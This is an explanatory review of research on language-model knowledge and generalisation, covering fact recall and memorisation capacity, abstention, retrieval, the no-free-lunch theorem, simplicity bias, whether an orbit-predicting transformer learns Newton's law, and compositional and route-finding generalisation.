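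Developers can also train models to decline questions they can't answer. About 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) were questions that taught the model to answer only when it knew the answer. The developers report that Beam learned to decline selectively rather than withhold answers everywhere. They also describe a trade-off, since declining too seldom leads to confident errors and declining too often makes a model safe but unhelpful.

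Being generally capable doesn't seem to make a model good at judging when to decline a question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites earlier work in which training models to reason made them worse at declining, and a test of 17 leading models which concluded that judging when to decline is largely independent of skill at solving tasks. Declining also only avoids a false statement and doesn't supply the missing birthday.

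### How often a model needs to see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, since a third of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

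BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was also over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

The researchers found evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of test questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both versions did badly on questions that had few. This is stronger evidence than the image study by Udandarao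 and colleagues, which had no such test.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that a moderate amount of extra web text would help much, because five separately collected sets of text largely agreed on which facts were common and which were rare, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They were no more hopeful about larger models. They extended the trend for BLOOM on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need 10^15 or 10^18 parameters (the paper gives both figures) to match people who could read the source.

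Both figures are far outside the range of the data. They also hold only if the training text stays the same, but developers later increased it from hundreds of billions of tokens to more than ten trillion. A fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's training data may have many more in a newer model's.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit can distinguish two equally likely possibilities, and a birthday takes about 8.5 bits because 2^8.5 is roughly 365. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated made-up biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models on these alone and calculated how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. The models held about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit per parameter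 after 100 exposures.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorizing it. They measured stored information as the number of bits the model saved in encoding the data. As they added data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, so the figure depends on the set-up.

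| Experiment | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Made-up biographies | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Made-up biographies | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits |

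Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The estimate depends on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain less than one bit of knowledge per word. The knowledge in the biographies they created is easier to count. Each biography contains about 47 bits, excluding the name and the place of work, which follows from the employer. A model with 7 billion parameters, storing 14 billion bits, could therefore hold about 300 million of them.

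By the same arithmetic, similar biographies of 8 billion people would fit into about 190 billion parameters, slightly more than BLOOM has. However, at about 70 tokens per biography, showing each one to the model 1,000 times would take 560 trillion tokens, around 43 times as much text as Felin and Holweg estimate the leading models of early 2024 were trained on. So for facts this simple, the need for repetition seems to limit what a model can learn more than its number of parameters does.

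Real training data make facts harder to learn, because most of the text is about something else. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts useless text. At 100 exposures per fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text, while at 1,000 exposures the loss was slight. Unrelated text therefore interferes most with learning rare facts. Marking the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

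### What tests of recall show

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on up to 1,400 questions about facts that are hard to infer from anything else, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. The questions come in seven levels of obscurity, which Li set mainly by checking which of six reference models could answer them. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. The second-hardest level consists of questions that a reference model with a trillion parameters had missed. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on it, and GPT-5 scored 43.9%. On the hardest level, the best models scored between 22% and 28%, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. The large models of 2026 clearly know many more obscure facts than BLOOM did, but not all of them.

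Li also found that models of the same size weren't improving over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's score. A later release date added 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the model size needed for a given level of reasoning ability has been shrinking. Letting a model reason before it answered raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but made no difference on the hardest level. We would expect this if these facts are arbitrary, since reasoning can help a model find something it has stored but can't supply a founding year it never learned.

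The scores depend partly on how often a model guesses, because Li counts "I don't know" as a failure. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li attributes this mostly to more frequent refusals.

Other tests take refusals into account. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions. They come from an earlier set, with duplicates removed and wrong answers corrected. The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. For example, a model that attempts 80 out of 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 55.6. The best score in the paper, reported in September 2025, was also 55.6, by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

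*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer. It covers commercially and academically important subjects, and models must answer without searching. A single combined score can still hide large differences between models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares two models that are both 85% accurate, one declining 5% of the questions and the other 40%. If the 85% refers to attempted answers, the first model gets 81 questions in 100 right and 14 wrong, and the second gets 51 right and 9 wrong. Beam's developers therefore report accuracy, wrong answers and refusals on AA-Omniscience separately.

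A low score on such tests doesn't always mean that the facts are hard to find. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia, which developers can easily include in training. The designers chose questions that were difficult for several open models, so the test concentrates on public facts that models recall poorly.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of academic knowledge at the frontier after leading models had passed 90% on the older MMLU test. According to *SCOPE* (2025), it has 2,500 questions from specialists in subjects ranging from topology to linguistics, many with diagrams or equations. The exam mixes recall with reasoning, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking. Tools also change what a score measures, because a model with tools may be able to look up a fact or run a calculation, while a model without them has only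 its parameters and reasoning.

### What search changes

In retrieval, a search tool finds documents that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then take the answer from those documents, even if it never learned it in training. A single page about a village can be enough to answer a question about it, and the model can use a new census figure without being retrained.

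Kandpal and colleagues used a simple keyword search to add three paragraphs from Wikipedia to each question. Accuracy rose for both common and rare facts, with the largest gain for rare ones. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraph themselves, models reversed their usual pattern and did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. The keyword search found the right passage somewhat less often for rare facts.

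Retrieval can help even when it adds no new information. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model may benefit from a database built entirely from its own training data. The database can keep an exact copy of a sentence that occurs once, whereas a model might need to see it hundreds of times to learn it.

Retrieval can also make ignorance easier to detect, because a search that finds nothing is a clear signal. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared the two kinds of memory using facts about invented people. When a fact was missing, a system based on retrieval recognised this about 99% of the time, compared with about 9% for a system that had learned the facts through training. The advantage is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these collections were small and tidy, and a web search rarely finds nothing.

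*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) took the idea further by training models to suppress what they remembered and rely on the evidence they were given. When the models could decline to answer questions, the share of their answers that were correct was on average 17.4 percentage points higher than for ordinary models. They also found slightly more of the correct answers, so the improvement didn't come from answering much less.

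A model that can search is limited by what someone has recorded and the search tool can find, rather than by what it remembers. It can't reach a private database or a parish register that exists only on paper. A search may also miss a page because the page spells a name differently, or because two villages share a name. Li ran into this problem when writing test questions. About 12% of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, didn't make clear which person, place or work they were about. In one varied group of obscure candidate facts, 33% to 46% failed a separate check against the web.

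Search also exposes a model to false material. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* reports that fabricated evidence led AI agents to commit to answers they could not have known, such as future prices and rainfall. A model can check a well-known fact against dozens of sources, but if only one page gives the population of a village, there may be nothing to check that figure against.

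## Why examples alone do not settle unseen cases

Sums, spelling and the orbits of planets follow rules, unlike a village's population, so a learner could find those rules from examples. But many rules fit the same examples. They give the same answers for every case the learner has seen and different answers for others, so the learner needs something besides the examples to choose between them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

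A box has three switches and a lamp. Each switch can be up or down, which gives eight settings, and hidden wiring determines whether the lamp is on at each one. We try five settings and write down whether the lamp is on. The lamp could be on or off at each of the other three, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wirings fit our notes.

Suppose we predict that the lamp will be on at all three untried settings. All three predictions are right for one of the eight wirings, two are right for three wirings, one is right for three wirings, and none are right for one wiring. That is 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 right predictions over eight wirings, or an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of three predictions has the same average, because at each untried setting the lamp is on in four of the wirings and off in the other four.

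Trying more settings doesn't help predict the rest. A box with 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 settings. After you try a million of them, any method of predicting whether the output is on or off for the other 48,576 still gets half of them right, averaged over all the wirings consistent with the results so far.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, there are as many rules for which the first does better on unseen cases as rules for which the second does. A large training set, few mistakes on it and a narrow choice of candidate rules do not together guarantee a low error on unseen cases. The theorem applies when answers are scored simply as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that other ways of scoring errors do allow some differences between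 methods. Under squared error, answering "50%" for every unseen case beats a confident guess on average, but only because it is more cautious.

The theorem also covers how developers choose between methods. In cross-validation, they hold back part of the training data, see which method predicts it best, and use that one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that did worst. Over all possible rules, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Hardly any scientist would use it, and Wolpert concludes that scientists must be making an assumption about the world that nobody has formally stated.

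*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. Most people would answer 0, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three examples and gives 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible answers. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some rules over others, to do better than chance on unseen cases.

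Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules does not justify choosing the simpler rule, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed answer to every number, in which all possible sets of answers are equally common. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But when a new number comes up on the fourth day, only one in 19 survives, the same share as on the first day. They suggest that real evolution did better because it didn't start from such an even mixture. Simple molecular machinery arises more often than complicated machinery, so life had a bias from the beginning.

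The theorem gives some support to Felin and Sako's claim that statistics about the past cannot go beyond it, since data without a bias don't determine the answers in unseen cases. But it applies to human scientists as well, so it can't show that people can do something machines can't. In both cases, the answer depends on the data and the bias, and what matters in practice is whether the bias suits the world.

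### Why the real world is easier

The theorem averages over all possible rules as if each were equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out how strange this assumption is. If every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data are from such a random draw in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, while a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by even 20 bits.

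Suppose we want to send the labels for a collection of pictures to someone who already has the pictures. We could send a plain list, or we could send a compressed trained neural network with the corrections needed to recover every label. Goldblum and colleagues found that the network and corrections took far less space than the list for two standard image collections and for most of the data tables they tried. Random labels would almost certainly not have allowed such a saving.

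They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the larger versions. Training on human text could explain this, so the researchers also examined untrained versions of GPT-2 with random parameters. These already produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, and training strengthened the tendency.

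A preference for simplicity helps because a short rule has few chances to fit the examples by accident. If a rule is a program of K bits and n is the number of training examples, then with 99% confidence

error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √((0.69K + 4.6) / 2n).

With 100,000 examples, a rule of 1,000 bits can be at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on the training examples. For a rule of 100,000 bits, the margin is 59 points, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. This guarantee applies to new cases from the same distribution as the training examples. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because it doesn't ensure that any short rule will fit the training examples, and none would for a randomly wired box with 20 switches.

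In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a network designed for photographs on these pictures. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense for this data, yet the network performed well. A version of the formula above accounted for nearly all of its success. The researchers conclude that real problems from very different fields share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle many of them, and that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models.

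That conclusion goes a little too far. Wolpert never claimed that all rules are equally likely in reality, and he points out that rejecting this assumption doesn't show which method to use. The learner's bias still has to match the rules that do occur. Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence of such a match, which makes their case stronger than simply saying that the world is orderly. They have to measure the match because the theorem shows that it can't be assumed.

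Whether a rule is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of rounding a number down to the nearest ten, which is trivial to write as a computer program but awkward to write as a polynomial. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the choice of language as part of the inductive bias, so that a preference for simplicity is itself a substantial assumption. It also warns that we would be arguing in a circle if we inferred from the success of machine learning that the world is simple, then used that simplicity to explain the success.

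Ebtekar and colleagues address this problem with a version of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. No computer can fully carry out this method, because that would require solving the halting problem. In their version, a program's length is measured relative to information someone already has. For someone with a copy of *Hamlet*, "the text of *Hamlet*" completely describes the play, while anyone else needs something close to the whole text. They prove that another method can predict better than theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This is an elegant justification for preferring simple rules, but it concerns a method that nobody can run, and they say the evidence is preliminary that today's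 leading systems roughly resemble it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a perfect score on new examples from the training distribution does not determine all of a model's behaviour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that good performance on ordinary test data therefore can't explain what is most useful about language models.

Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings all obey two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in the training data. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb, which gives three of each letter. But what it adds does not affect its loss, because the loss is an average over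 strings that do occur.

The trained model completed 43.7% of such openings with equal numbers of a's and b's, while an untrained one never did. The researchers then trained two more models, adding examples that encouraged the first rule in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings, but they differed widely in how often they followed the rule after an unfamiliar opening. So the 43.7% rate must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

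Language models have a similar problem with text that is possible but extremely rare. Using a simplified model of how text arises, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a language model's loss can be as close to ideal as we like while the model fails at in-context learning, which means learning from examples in a prompt. They start with a model that can do this and swap its two most probable answers after a few such prompts. Long prompts of this form are so rare that the change barely affects the average loss. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, although a model with near-ideal loss can also succeed at it, and real language models do learn from examples in prompts.

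The same gap can appear when developers train a model further. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on another task.

### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality" is hard to test on human language, because nobody can write down the whole reality behind it. The claim is easier to test on planetary motion. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides, comets and falling apples. A model that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law.

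Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets of varying distances, orbit shapes and masses. Positions were a week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the other half. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each of the two coordinates into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, which together covered 100 times the distance from the earth to the sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word.

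The model accurately predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats each planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine everything that happens next. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples, each with 100 inputs, and used a different simple formula for each set to calculate the answers from the state. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set and recorded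 its answers for new inputs.

If the model had organised its knowledge around the state, any one copy should give nearly the same answer to two inputs with nearly the same state, and usually different answers to inputs with different states. The researchers compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state directly. The copies did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

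A second test was more concrete. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find out what law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they applied the same procedure to an oracle that had the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

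One possible objection to the force test is that the force depends on a planet's mass, which the orbits do not reveal. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so a heavy planet follows the same orbit as a light one. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the model two true force values from each test orbit, which is enough for someone who knows the law to work out the rest. They also trained a model on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around each other does reveal the masses. The results were nearly the same. The formula for the force was now F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong.

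The board game Othello gave a more mixed result. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the probe showed only a weak tendency to treat positions according to the pieces on the board. All the networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. We would expect this from training on next moves, since a model can always choose a legal move without tracking the colour of every piece.

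However, training on the games helped considerably with new tasks. After further training to tell whether black or white had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. So the transformer trained on games had learned a good deal about the board, even though it didn't use the whole board consistently. A model can therefore do poorly on the probe and still have learned something it can use elsewhere.

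### What the orbit model was missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure in the orbit experiment to three assumptions that the original model lacked.

The first is that nearby points in space are similar. The model initially represented each of the 7,000 bins with a random list of numbers, so bin 3,000 was no more closely related to bin 3,001 than to bin 10. It had to learn the order of the bins from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the original trained model and found that it had learned the order only roughly. When they tried to read the true coordinates from its internal representation of the bins, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model with such a poor map can hardly calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

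More data does improve the map. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, the remaining error followed a power law,

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Going from 128 bins to 7,000 takes about 100 times as much, although this extends the formula beyond the 1,024 bins on which they fitted it. With 7,000 bins, the gains also slowed at large amounts of data. Using fewer bins was much more effective, but it makes the positions coarser. A model can avoid the problem altogether by working with the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in which case it doesn't have to learn that 3.01 is close to 3.02.

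Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues explain this by the second missing assumption, stability. A model that predicts many steps ahead uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this buildup because they restrict every prediction to a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect input. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because errors still grew when there was too little and the pattern was hidden when there was too much. With the right amount, models using ordinary numbers outperformed the best models with bins at every training size they tried.

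These two changes gave accurate and stable predictions, but still not Newton's law. The third assumption is that the future depends only on the immediate past. The difference between a planet's last two positions shows how fast and in which direction it is moving, and its current position determines the acceleration that the sun's gravity causes. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

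Earlier positions add nothing to this calculation, so Liu and colleagues varied the context length, here the number of past positions the model could use. They then tested how accurately a simple linear formula could read the gravitational force and the measurements that define the planet's ellipse from inside the network.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) |
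|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 past positions, the model appears to fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue along it. With only two, it represents the force. The change between the two is gradual. Models with longer contexts also predict better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. A developer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen one that appears to fit an ellipse rather than represent the force.

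The evidence that the second kind of model learned Newton's law is weaker than the title *From Kepler to Newton* suggests. In these simulations the sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which is much easier to represent than a law that also involves two varying masses. Reading a quantity from inside a network also doesn't prove the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how a model adapts to new tasks. Liu and colleagues relied on internal readings, so it is unclear whether their two-position model would pass the inductive bias probe. They acknowledge that their method works only if someone already knows which quantity to look for.

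Even so, the two studies together are good evidence against simply adding more data of the same kind. Training on twenty billion tokens did not produce Newton's law, but changing how the model received positions and how long its context was brought it much closer. The first two assumptions are very general, since smoothness and tolerance of small errors are useful for almost any moving object. The third, a context of two positions, is less neutral, because Liu and colleagues chose it knowing the form of Newton's equations, and a scientist studying an unknown process would not have that knowledge. It is still a much weaker hint than the laws of motion, which earlier researchers built in when they recovered the law of gravity with a neural network.

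Simulations with several heavy bodies pulling on one another might also have helped, though neither team tested this. Every orbit in the main simulations was a perfect ellipse, so a model that fitted ellipses could predict as well as one that used the law of gravity. With several heavy bodies, the orbits would no longer have been ellipses. Fitting ellipses would then have raised the loss, so training might have favoured a model that used the law.

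### How much this shows about language models

Part of the argument applies to models of any size. The orbit predictor shows that a model can predict accurately without a correct world model, and Reizinger and colleagues' reasoning about rare prompts doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But neither shows that large language models lack world models.

A language model trains on far more varied material than perfect ellipses, including textbooks that state Newton's law and thousands of problems that apply it. A shortcut that works for one kind of text may fail for another, so variety can rule out some of the false rules that fit the ellipses. Reizinger and colleagues cite a sign that such training can carry over even to images. Chinchilla, which learned mainly from text, could be used to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size.

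Some of the remedies don't carry over to language models either. These models can't be restricted to the last two tokens, because a word may refer to a person introduced several pages earlier. The problem with bins may be more relevant, because many language models also start with random representations of tokens and have to learn from examples which tokens are related, including those that stand for numbers.

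Vafa and colleagues also ran one small test on large language models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, along with ten values of the force in each. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting the sun but did not say that the values were forces. The models had to predict the remaining force values, and most of their answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so the likely difficulty was recognising that it applied to these numbers. But five solar systems are very few, the prompt left out a clue that a physics student would normally get, and developers have since released much stronger models. The test shows that a model can fail to use a law that was in its training data, but it does not show how often current models fail in this way.

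## New combinations, longer problems and unfamiliar puzzles

People understand most new sentences easily because they already know the words and the ways of combining them. Many problems that users give to AI systems also combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers call success on such cases compositional generalisation. Length generalisation is when a learner trained on short problems succeeds on longer ones. A learner that has learned the underlying rule should manage both, whereas one that has learned which words or steps usually go together may manage neither.

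### Copying numbers and learning to "jump"

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that the standard neural networks of the time couldn't fully learn some very simple rules, such as copying. Someone who hears that a rose is a rose and a tulip is a tulip can complete "a blicket is a ..." without knowing what a blicket is.

Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. In such a network, a separate unit produces each digit, and training adjusts the connections to each unit using that unit's own errors. Producing 0 was always correct for the last unit, so training never pushed it to copy its input, and training the other units to copy didn't change its connections. Marcus thought that people use a rule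 with a variable, "whatever comes in goes out", and that a good model of the mind needs a way to represent such variables.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this kind of argument into a larger test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). In their test, SCAN, a network must translate simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Networks trained on a random selection of the commands got nearly all the others right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on many commands with verbs such as "walk" and "run", but gave them "jump" only on its own. These networks almost never translated "jump twice" and similar commands correctly. Networks also did badly when the correct sequence of actions was longer than any in training.

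In 2023 the same two researchers published a response to their own result, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained an ordinary transformer, with no built-in rules of grammar, on a long series of small tasks. Each task had its own invented words and grammar, and each prompt included a few worked examples. A word could mean a red circle in one task and something else in the next, so remembering meanings was useless, but the skill of combining words according to the examples carried over. After this training, the network combined new words about as systematically as people who saw the same examples. It solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly but still failed on longer sequences.

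So the failures of 1998 and 2018 came at least partly from the networks' training data, and were not a general property of neural networks. But Lake and Baroni designed their tasks to teach recombination, and ordinary text isn't arranged to do that.

### How variety rules out shortcuts

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) examined more closely when a network learns a rule with variables. They used puzzles like "mango lamp mango, river cloud", but with arbitrary tokens instead of real words. The third word repeats the first, so the missing sixth word is "river". If the puzzle began "mango lamp lamp", the answer would be "cloud". These patterns are called ABA and ABB.

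A network can solve these puzzles by comparing the third word with the first two, which works for any words. But some training data also allow a shortcut. In one version, half the words appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. The third word alone is then enough to identify the pattern, because a word from the first group means ABA and a word from the second means ABB.

Networks trained on this version scored almost perfectly on ordinary test puzzles. Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the two groups, so that the shortcut pointed to the wrong pattern while the rule stayed the same. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded. This is probably because the shortcut requires learning each word's role separately, while the comparison is equally simple for any number of words.

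The researchers also tested whether the networks represent the pattern separately from the words. They calculated the average internal activity at the third word for each pattern, then took a new ABA puzzle and replaced the ABA average with the ABB average, leaving the words unchanged. If the network represents the pattern separately, its answer should switch from "river" to "cloud". With two patterns and 100 words, answers switched only 5% of the time. With 500 or more words, they switched nearly every time. Using ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words to 95%. Increasing the number of distinct training puzzles from 200 to 100,000 also raised the rate, from near zero to 100%.

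Variety wasn't strictly necessary. When Li and Webb kept training the small-vocabulary networks long after they had reached high accuracy, the rate eventually rose sharply for those networks too. Until then, they had been getting the right answers in a different way, and their ordinary test scores didn't reflect the change.

The same results appeared in networks without attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the design of the network. This partly answers Marcus. However, all the networks in the study represented a token by the same list of numbers whether it appeared as input or output, while the units in Marcus's network had no such shared representation. Every word in the tests had also appeared in training, even if only in the other role. The networks were also small (the standard transformer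 had about 94 million parameters with a vocabulary of 10,000 words) and developed only some of the mechanisms that earlier work had found in large language models.

### Shortest routes on new maps

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find shortest routes, so that they could test new maps separately from longer routes. The maps were grids of junctions with some connections blocked. In the first stage of training, the models saw random walks on all the maps, including those used in later tests, and so learned which junctions are next to each other. In the second stage, they saw shortest routes on a single map with 2,000 junctions. Each question gave a start and a destination, and the answer was a list of moves north, south, east or west. The models had to answer without writing out any intermediate reasoning.

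A test map was therefore only partly new, since the models had wandered around it but had never seen a shortest route on it. On three such maps, of different sizes and with different connections, they found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. They can't have done this by remembering routes, so they must have learned something general about how to get closer to a destination.

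The models' success fell steeply on longer routes, even on the map they had trained on. One possible reason is that small errors add up. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 82% of 20-step routes but only 37% of 100-step routes. Tong and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the failures by cutting each long route in half, so that each half was no longer than the training routes, and asking for the halves separately.

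| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Model finds both halves separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Model finds the whole route, in cases where it finds both halves | 81.1% | 58.9% |

On the longest routes, the model failed in about four out of ten cases where it could do both halves. If errors only added up, it should nearly always have managed the whole route in these cases. The halves became only slightly harder as the routes grew, so most of the decline came from joining them. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model applies a rule reliably a certain number of times but becomes unreliable when it has to keep going.

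### What improved the routes and what did not

The choice of training examples made a large difference on new maps. With a small fixed number of examples, models succeeded 94% of the time when every example was a different question, and 82% when there were fewer questions with 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues varied how many of the map's junctions appeared in the questions (coverage) and how many destinations they paired with each starting point (diversity). Once about two-thirds of the junctions appeared, success reached roughly 90% with anything from four to 128 destinations per starting point. When few junctions appeared, adding destinations didn't compensate and sometimes made the results worse.

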